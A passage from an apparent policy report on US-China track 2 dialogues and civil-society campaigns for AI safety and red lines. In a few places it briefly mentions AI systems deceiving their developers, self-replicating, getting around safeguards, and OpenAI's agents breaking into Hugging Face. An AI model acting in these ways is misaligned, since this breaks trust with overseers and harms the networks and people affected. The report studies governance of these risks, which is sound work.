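| Military AI talks, in Thailand in 2024 | Not named in press reports | Former officials and other experts with government ties | Autonomous weapons, testing and accidents | Draft standards, discussed with the Pentagon |
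| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | Leading AI scientists | Mostly scientists, with some policy experts and company staff | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI | A joint statement after each of the first four meetings |
| Singapore conference, April 2025 | Singapore's government | More than 100 people from universities, companies and public institutes | Priorities for safety research | The Singapore Consensus |

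AI also comes up in broader talks. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) resulted from the eighth meeting in a series that also covers semiconductors. Europeans have their own dialogue with China. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026), CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group based in Geneva, hosted four meetings on AI and international security between 2024 and 2025.

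The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has lasted seven years, through a pandemic and two changes of American president. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that by spring 2024 the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should obey the law of war. In particular, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The teams also agreed that such weapons need "appropriate" human oversight and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The points on the law of war and human oversight are loose enough for both armed forces to accept them and still build very different weapons.

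The glossary is a more practical product. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published, so that a negotiator could see where the governments use the same word to mean different things. They did not try to agree on a single definition of each term.

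DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, on the military talks. He recalls that the American and Chinese participants talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. For example, where the Americans said "system", the Chinese used a word that translated as "platform".

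The group then moved from principles to cases. In one exercise, an algorithm's mistake causes one imaginary country's weapon to hit another's plane and kill the pilot. The players saw that if relations were tense, no one would believe the attack was unintended unless the country that owned the weapon had already done a great deal to show how it tested such systems. A former American official who took part told DefenseScoop that this was a "big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles. The Chinese participants might describe it differently.

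The exercise led to work on standards for testing and for investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators take over after a fatal failure, so each needs some other reason to trust that the other will find the cause and withdraw the weapon until it is repaired. The American participants hoped to finalise the proposed standards in Thailand. Drafting such standards seems the most useful kind of track 2 work, because it gives officials a specific problem and a draft solution, much as the black-box proposal did in 1962.

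### What the scientists' statements asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) work more publicly. Their conveners include Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, and two Chinese scientists at Tsinghua, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. In the first statement, from a meeting near Oxford in October 2023, participants asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including copies of open ones. They also proposed immediately shutting down any system that crossed certain red lines, and said developers should spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

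In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists specified the red lines. No AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
2. unduly increase its own power and influence
3. substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

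The later statements focused more on enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked governments to agree on minimum preparations, such as registering models and setting "tripwires" (warning signs that oblige someone to act). Developers would have to show that their systems would stay within the red lines, and new funds would pay for independent research on verification. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 repeated the demand for proof of safety, called for red lines that others could verify, and warned that some AI systems already showed signs of deceiving their developers.

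These statements are useful partly because of who signs them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American organization, noted that senior people in American AI companies had repeatedly warned of catastrophic risks, but that it knew of fewer such warnings from the heads of Chinese companies. Some of the people who signed the Beijing statement came from companies, so it gave foreigners a public record of concern that had been hard to find.

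The Beijing statement's red lines have no enforcement. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they came close to crossing the fourth line and arguably did, depending on what counts as serious harm. The statement gives nobody the job of deciding whether a line has been crossed or of responding if one has, and it has never bound the companies most able to cross them.

The Singapore Consensus is less demanding and involved more people. It came out of a conference where researchers from American and Chinese universities met staff from leading companies and public AI safety institutes. The conference was closer to track 1.5 than to track 2, because a government convened it and some participants worked for public bodies. The text sorts research problems into three groups: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems after release.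 It argues that competitors can cooperate on research that would give none of them much of an advantage, as aircraft makers do on safety. It doesn't address policy, which probably made agreement easier, and it doesn't commit anyone to funding the research.

### What reached governments?

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, calls the recurring dialogues "essential forums" for candid technical discussion. That judgement doesn't cover what happened after the meetings.

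The clearest route from these dialogues to government is through the Pentagon. Before the Thailand meeting, the American team met officials who worked on policy and emerging technology, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that former officials can "just go talk to our old colleagues" over a beer, and hoped that the Chinese did something similar. This shows that the ideas reached officials on the American side, but the report of the meeting gives no example of the Pentagon changing a rule because of them.

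In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to start talks on AI. The same participant thought AI would probably not have been among the seven results of that summit without track 2, because officials had to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible, but the participant was anonymous and had an interest in crediting track 2. Public alarm about AI had also grown in the year since ChatGPT's release, and both governments had signed the Bletchley declaration two weeks earlier. Testimony from the officials who drew up the summit agenda would be much better evidence.

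The history of "red lines" shows how hard it is to trace an idea. The scientists who met near Oxford proposed red lines for AI in October 2023. In January 2024, Premier Li Qiang said at Davos that there were red lines AI must not cross. The scientists published their list two months later. Li may have picked up the idea from the Chinese participants or their colleagues, and his speech may have influenced the list. But "red line" is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, so he could easily have used it without hearing it from them.

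The spread of concern about losing control of AI is just as ambiguous. A think tank under China's industry ministry warned in November 2023 that large models could escape control with catastrophic results, but the first IDAIS meeting had taken place only weeks earlier and is unlikely to have prompted the warning. Chinese researchers were writing nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of advanced models by spring 2024, up from about six a month the year before, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. Foreign dialogues may have encouraged Chinese scientists who were already worried, which would be useful but hard to detect in official documents.

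Even a good proposal from a track 2 dialogue may have no obvious recipient in government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or of diplomacy about their risks. The Treasury, the State Department, the Commerce Department and several security agencies each have part of the job. Responsibility in China is also divided. A track 2 group can brief the Pentagon on weapons testing, which the Pentagon carries out itself, but it would be much less clear whom to brief on a common way of reporting AI accidents.

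Tsinghua CISS draws a similar conclusion in a Chinese commentary on the renewed official talks. It says that IDAIS and other unofficial dialogues have already discussed many of the technical questions, and that the main obstacle is now political. It wants governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before the talks. That request suits Beijing, but CISS may still be right about the main obstacle.

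### Did track 2 prepare the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons?

The best candidate for a track 2 success is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached almost the same position by spring 2024. They kept their dialogue discreet partly to help the two governments gain confidence in talking to each other directly.

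The order of events does little to show that track 2 dialogues influenced governments, because the experts would have agreed first either way. Any influence the dialogues had was on the Chinese government, because the United States did not need persuading. It had already promised in its 2022 nuclear strategy to keep a human involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar promise.

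Several kinds of evidence could show that the dialogue contributed to the promise, but none is public. A Chinese briefing paper might cite the dialogue, or a Chinese negotiator might recall learning there that the promise would not restrict other military uses of AI. The official text might borrow an unusual phrase from the experts' drafts. It would also help to know whether Chinese officials resisted the idea until someone from the Tsinghua team briefed them.

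Kimmel mentions that the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, so officials could instead have settled the wording there, without outside help. The dialogue may still have assured each side that the other would not find the subject absurd or threatening, but for now that is a reasonable guess.

### Finding subjects that both sides can discuss

Saad Siddiqui and colleagues looked for promising dialogue topics in documents instead of asking participants. For their 2025 study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, they read more than 40 policy and company documents from the United States and China in the original languages. They classified the risks each document raised and the ways of governing AI it proposed, using categories adapted from an existing archive of AI rules, and looked for overlap between the two countries.

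They found strong or moderate overlap on several points, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, and support for involving many kinds of participants in governance. An advantage of this method is that it does not depend on who attends a meeting. But similar wording can hide different aims. Kimmel notes that when Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he might have meant protecting China's own technology from foreigners as much as protecting users. Agreement on paper also cannot show whether two governments would make progress if they discussed the subject.

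Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from track 2 and AI safety work to rate twelve topics for official dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. He took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues and others from press coverage of the planned official talks. Feasibility meant the chance that an official dialogue would make meaningful progress, given the many ways such dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

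With groups this small, one person can change the result. If one of the six track 2 participants had answered 1 instead of 5, the group's average for that topic would have dropped by two-thirds of a point. The track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic, but the same six people rated all twelve, so two unusually hopeful participants could have raised every average.

The difference in experience may still be real. A track 2 meeting can succeed without either government giving anything up, so people who attend many of them may come to expect too much from official talks. The former officials may expect too little, because their pessimism comes from experience under three presidents, mostly on other subjects, and AI may involve more shared dangers than trade did. Kimmel advises the AI safety community to make its case in terms that veterans of official talks find credible, and officials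 to get closer to the track 2 meetings.

### How organisers design a dialogue

In 2023, Guest and colleagues drew up design rules for AI safety dialogues. They relied on Cold War conferences, track 2 handbooks and their own experience, and warned that all three were imperfect guides.

They recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Whether to publish participants' names is a harder question. Secrecy protects people whose employers or governments might object, and keeps one controversial guest from discrediting the others. Lyndon Johnson's administration, for instance, avoided Pugwash because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges. But naming participants makes a meeting more credible. When biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering, they admitted journalists,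 and the main organiser later thought this had kept the meeting from looking like a conspiracy. Organisers can also compromise by naming only some participants. The digital economy dialogue keeps its discussions off the record but publishes its full list of members.

Participants from third countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between two powers, but they also make agreement harder and may give one side an advantage. Guest and colleagues found that the ten countries that produced the most AI research were the United States, China, India and seven clear American allies. Inviting the best experts from all ten would leave the Chinese participants heavily outnumbered. IDAIS accepts some of this risk because its subject concerns everyone. A two-sided meeting suits the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue better because it is about how the American and Chinese armed forces make decisions.

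The venue should be somewhere neither side controls and both can enter without visa trouble, such as Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS instead balanced its locations, holding two of its first four meetings in Europe and two in China. The schedule should also leave time for participants to eat and travel together, because they often say more at dinner than in formal sessions.

When participants change between meetings, more people get to know each other, but less well. Suppose ten Americans and ten Chinese attend four meetings. If the same twenty people come each time, 100 cross-border pairs meet four times each. If half of each team is new at every meeting after the first, 325 pairs meet, but only about 1.2 times each on average. Keeping the same people is better for a delicate subject such as nuclear weapons, while turnover is better for spreading technical ideas or making it likely that someone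 in a ministry will know whom to call.

People outside the room can learn from a published readout that experts on both sides are worried. Guest and colleagues hope this will help when each side neglects safety because it expects the other to do the same. However, participants may spend their time negotiating the text, which can contain only what everyone is willing to sign. IDAIS accepts these drawbacks, while the Brookings–Tsinghua team has mostly preferred to work quietly, which makes its influence harder to judge.

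Guest and colleagues also suggest spending little time on military uses of AI, because discussing national security encourages people to think about winning. Two of the main dialogues focus on military uses. This could be defended on the grounds that an accident between armed forces is among the most likely ways for AI to start a war, and someone has to discuss it. The participants in these two dialogues are mostly security experts who would think about rivalry anyway, so the advice makes more sense for meetings of scientists.

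### Do the Chinese participants speak for their state?

Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than American participants. The state has more influence over universities and companies in China, and some research institutes there are partly governmental. In the military talks, the former American official described one participant as "a Chinese official". This participant once suggested, perhaps as a joke, that a 75% safety level would be enough for a weapon, and that failure would mean "one dead American".

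Organisers reply that such ties are a reason to interpret remarks carefully, but that excluding people who have them would defeat the purpose of the dialogues. AI Safety in China describes Chinese experts' published views as separate from official policy but able to shape the domestic debate. American participants have ties too, since some of them brief the Pentagon before and after a meeting.

Participants may also know less about their government's plans than foreigners assume. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the leaders of Chinese laboratories at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 reported no government pressure to stop publishing their models. The press was already reporting that Beijing might restrict exports of advanced models, and by late October Concordia AI's newsletter was describing new Chinese export controls on AI. The laboratory leaders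 may have been sincere. Guest and colleagues therefore want participants to understand the limits of each other's influence from the start, so that they do not feel betrayed if a government or company does something its own experts had not expected.

### Do the talks leak technical knowledge?

An expert who explains why a model is dangerous may also reveal how to build a more capable one. Guest and colleagues expect three kinds of harm from such disclosures: employers may refuse to let their staff attend, rivals may advance faster, and more groups may acquire the knowledge, which makes any later agreement harder. They recommend setting rules against sharing technical details, choosing participants who will follow those rules, and discussing concepts rather than methods.

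The former official in the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, and did not mind: "We actually want to impart information." Whether this is wise depends largely on the subject. It makes sense for testing standards, which make both countries safer when both use them, but not for prompts that get a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. According to the 2025 study of where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on technical AI safety, verification methods and shared protocols are relatively suitable because they reveal less that a rival could misuse.

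Talks can do harm even if no information leaks. Guest and colleagues, and people they know, have repeatedly seen warnings about AI make others more eager for their own side to develop it. A dialogue makes matters worse if it convinces a general that AI could be decisive but not that it could escape control. Facilitators can reduce this risk by keeping the discussion to accidents and safeguards, but they cannot control what participants conclude.

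### Do they give governments an excuse to do nothing?

Governments can point to friendly meetings of experts while avoiding any commitment. Ryan Hass and David Edelman, two American members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue who have both worked in government, respond to such doubts in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman says nobody wants a conversation for its own sake. He argues that officials have no time for a hundred hours of dialogue or a fifty-page study of each question, so they rely on outsiders to explore ideas that officials can later adopt or disown.

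Hass describes progress over the seven years as "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. That may well be accurate, but no disappointing meeting could count as evidence against it. Organisers would answer the objection better if they announced in advance what they meant to finish, such as the next terms in a glossary or a set of testing standards, and later reported whether either government had used it. They could do this without revealing who said what.

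The dialogues would also be a weak excuse for avoiding a commitment, because governments that want to avoid one have plenty of other excuses and put almost nothing into the meetings. A dialogue does more damage if it takes up the time of the few experts an official delegation needs, or if officials postpone their own talks to wait for its results. There is no sign that either has happened on AI.

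### Do the same few people attend?

Track 2 dialogues on AI involve, to a large extent, the same people and institutions. Bengio, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan all signed IDAIS statements and helped to write the Singapore Consensus. CISS co-hosts both the dialogue with Brookings and the one with European experts. Agreement between dialogues is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people wrote their conclusions.

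Organisers argue for inviting the same people back because trust takes time and few people are expert in both AI and diplomacy. Repeated meetings also mean that participants don't have to start again with definitions. But Xu and Sun observed a shortage of scientists and industry experts, and *The State of AI Safety in China* also found few specialists in biological and computer security.

Organisers could keep a small core group and change the specialists to suit the subject. The Thailand group planned to turn to the use of generative AI in making chemical and biological weapons, for which it would need biologists more than generals. Officials can also join, though discussion is then less frank. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported that Chinese government agencies and local authorities met the Asia Society and other Americans in Beijing in August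 2026, with AI on the agenda. Including officials helps turn ideas into decisions faster, but it does not bring in the engineers who would have to carry out those decisions.

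## What can civil society and the public contribute through track 3?

Track 2 dialogues on AI involve a fairly small group of specialists who mostly meet in private, while track 3 involves larger numbers of campaigners, company employees and ordinary citizens, who usually act in public. These people can put a subject on the agenda, give public consent to an agreement, and monitor whether governments and companies keep it. There is some evidence that they have influenced the agenda on AI, but very little that they have done the other two.

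### Putting AI safety on the agenda

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories want governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed by summer 2026, including OpenAI's chief scientist, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

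The campaigners suggest possible red lines, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission, but they leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easy to sign, because people worried about children and people worried about bioweapons could both support it, but it also postponed the hardest argument, which is about which red lines to adopt.

The organisers report that they engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months. They say the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation, came up "independently" at every workshop. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because one campaign convened all six workshops and many participants had probably read its material.

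AI is already on the UN's agenda. In September 2026, speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two weeks before, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 21 September, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems crossed defined thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

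The campaign's effect is much harder to judge. The earlier count, five, was from two months before ChatGPT's release, so most of the increase would probably have happened without the campaign. The 22 leaders pointed to AI systems that had recently got around safeguards and broken into real computer networks, and OpenAI's agents may have alarmed them more than any letter did. A campaign can still matter at such a moment, because frightened politicians look for a ready-made proposal.

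The leaders' statement was also much weaker than the campaigners wanted. They had suggested, as a first step by the end of 2026, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. The leaders' statement neither invited nor launched negotiations, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The next day, Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, in *Statement*).

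His institute had made a simpler and more drastic demand in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Support from such different people makes it harder to dismiss the idea as partisan. It did not win over the White House, though, and Trump told the Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

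### Why employees have more leverage

Employees can put more pressure on AI companies than most petitioners can, because the companies need their engineers. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. This is probably the clearest case of employees changing what an AI company did, but other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

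Employees tried something similar in early 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons under a $200 million contract. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, more than a thousand people at Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their employers to keep to the same limits.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 was more ambitious, because it called for slower AI development across the industry. It seems to have influenced company leaders, since Amodei took up its idea in a September essay with a very similar title, though the attack on Hugging Face might have persuaded him by itself. The letter had less visible effect on the US government, to which the employees had addressed it, and the White House accord that followed does not slow AI development.

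An employee's strongest threat is to leave, but if the most worried people resign, less worried people may replace them, and the company loses those most likely to object next time.

### Finding out what the public would accept

The Statement on Superintelligence makes public support a condition for lifting its proposed ban, so someone would have to measure that support. The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. About 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for that answer, and respondents did not have to weigh the downsides a ban might have, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead.

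Organisers of citizens' panels try to overcome the second problem by giving participants time and information. In autumn 2023 Connected by Data, a British campaign group, set up a People's Panel on AI with eleven people recruited by lottery and chosen to reflect the population's diversity. The panel spent several days at public events around the Bletchley summit, questioned experts and wrote recommendations together, though no government had committed to responding. The members wanted a global governing body for AI that included citizens, training for workers whose jobs would change, and a plan to raise public awareness.

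Eleven people are too few to represent a country. If one person in ten holds a view, there is a 31% chance that a random group of eleven will include nobody who holds it (0.9^11). With sixty people, the chance is about 0.2%.

A deliberative poll involves many more people. The organisers survey a sample of the population, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, then ask the same survey questions again. A control group that doesn't join the discussions shows how much opinion would have shifted anyway. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran such a poll on AI chatbots for Meta in 2023, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, majorities in each country found it acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans, or to use a person's past conversations, as long as users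 knew about it.

People in four countries can evidently reach similar conclusions about a technical subject. But they were discussing a company's products, and the company paid for the discussions. Nobody asked them whether they would accept foreign inspectors in their country's data centres in return for inspections in China. Their answers to that would be closer to what a negotiator would need to know.

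A panel's opinion also has to reach someone with a duty to consider it. In 2017, 64% of an Irish citizens' assembly set up by parliament voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee studied the assembly's report, and in a referendum the next year 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly had shown politicians fairly accurately what voters would accept. Organisers of AI panels have had no comparable route to a decision, though *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) argues that the UN should draw on the public's wish to be included.

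### What 1,500 submissions changed

The UN consulted organisations and individuals for six months before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) summarises the more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop, use and regulate AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Respondents asked for the process to continue in more than 500 submissions. The ITU calls this an area of consensus, although it is only about a third of the submissions.

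Most UN members have no frontier developer to regulate, but they can use computing power and trained staff immediately, so the ranking doesn't show that governments are indifferent to safety. It also doesn't show what the public thinks, because organisations that already campaign on AI are the most likely to write in.

The outcome was closer to the governments' priorities. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the two co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries' capacities, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. None is mainly about the safety of advanced models. The list also omits red lines, although the Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had named an agreed definition of them as a critical outcome, and Global Partners Digital,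 a British group, had campaigned for them in *Drawing the Line* (2026). The co-chairs were looking for convergence, so they would leave out a subject that divided governments, however many people had written about it.

Participants in a side event that the Global Network Initiative helped to organise complained that nobody could see how their contributions had affected the result. The new co-chairs could easily fix this before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, by publishing the main proposals they receive, with a sentence on why they adopted or rejected each.

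### Watching whether others keep their word

Campaigners can already practise holding companies to their commitments by monitoring voluntary pledges. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to be open, to some extent, about how they and outsiders assess their models. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation, which it published some weeks later. PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, and that August sixty British parliamentarians signed its open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

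The campaign persuaded legislators to treat a voluntary pledge as something a company could break, but nobody has shown that it changed how Google releases models. The violation was also easy to spot, because anyone could see that a document was missing. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, likewise depends heavily on what the companies disclose.

Only insiders are likely to notice a secret training run. Suppose 200 people know about one, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 87% (1 − 0.99^200). If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. Both figures are probably too high, because colleagues influence one another, but they show how much laws protecting whistleblowers could help verify a limit on training. California's 2025 frontier AI law includes some protection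 of this kind.

### Pressure on one side

Independent advocacy is far more restricted in China than in the United States. A 2017 law puts foreign non-governmental organisations under police supervision and requires those that open an office to find an official Chinese sponsor. Chinese groups that want legal status must register with the state, and a group that embarrassed the government could lose that status. PauseAI could hardly protest outside DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou as it can outside a laboratory in San Francisco.

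This matters partly because, as in the whistleblower example, an American violation would be much more likely to be exposed than a Chinese one. Washington would therefore want more intrusive inspections in China than it accepted at home, and Beijing would object. A second problem is that protest slows only the companies that have to respond to it. Campaigners can avoid this by demanding limits that take effect only when both countries accept them, though some want their own country to stop regardless of what China does.

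The effect on bargaining is harder to predict. Chinese negotiators can follow American protests and might wait for public pressure to improve the American offer. But American opponents of a deal are also free to campaign, which can strengthen the American bargaining position.

China's public also has some influence. After Beijing residents complained online about smog in 2011, the city began publishing figures for fine particles in 2012. Worries about jobs or children could produce similar pressure over AI. The Chinese signatures on the red lines call suggest that officials tolerate the idea. However, most come from professors, research institutes and a company, which could not easily campaign against their government.

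### Whose civil society?

Groups from rich countries dominate many international forums because they can pay staff to follow the process and fly to the meetings. The UN's written consultation drew wider participation. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Attending was harder than submitting in writing. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions found too few women and Indigenous people represented and little opportunity to talk directly with governments. They also asked the UN to help participants from the Global South get visas.

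Wider participation changes what people ask for. The coalitions' list of uses to prohibit or suspend starts with biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, and ends with AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Only the last of these is among the red lines that scientists drew up in Beijing in 2024. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO members, including China, endorsed a non-binding text that opposed using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But adding an enforceable ban on surveillance to a treaty about dangerous models would give China a strong reason to refuse the whole treaty. Separate agreements would probably serve both causes better, though rights groups may reasonably fear that governments would never negotiate the one on surveillance.

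### Inside the room or outside it?

Aneja and Gupta want formal ways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and recommendations. Otherwise, they argue, senior officials set the terms and everyone else only comments. Other fields offer some support for this. Peace has lasted longer after agreements that included civil society, and campaigners worked closely with the governments that wrote the landmine ban. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, also asked for industry and other stakeholders to take part "on equal footing with governments". If developers get that and civil society doesn't, companies will be the only outsiders officials hear from.

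One argument for staying outside the negotiations is that it protects a group's independence. A group that helped to write a weak text will find it awkward to condemn it, and governments can cite the group's presence as proof that they listened. Open proceedings can also harden positions. The political scientist David Stasavage argued in 2004 that negotiators have more reason to posture when their public is watching, because an uncompromising stand shows their loyalty. Trump's speech to the General Assembly fits this pattern. Three days after he rejected global control of AI there, his government announced an incident channel that it had agreed with China in private. But he objects to multilateral rules more than to bilateral ones, so he might have rejected global control in private too.

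Civil society's role can differ from one stage to the next. Officials could consult campaigners and citizens' panels before the talks, bargain in private, and publish the text before any state ratifies it. Once an agreement was in force, civil society would need a right to complain more than a seat at meetings. The International Labour Organization lets trade unions and employers' associations file a complaint that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified. An AI agreement could let any registered group submit evidence of a violation and oblige the inspectors to reply. China would probably insist on approving the groups on its territory, so the right should extend to foreign groups and to individuals who have left China.
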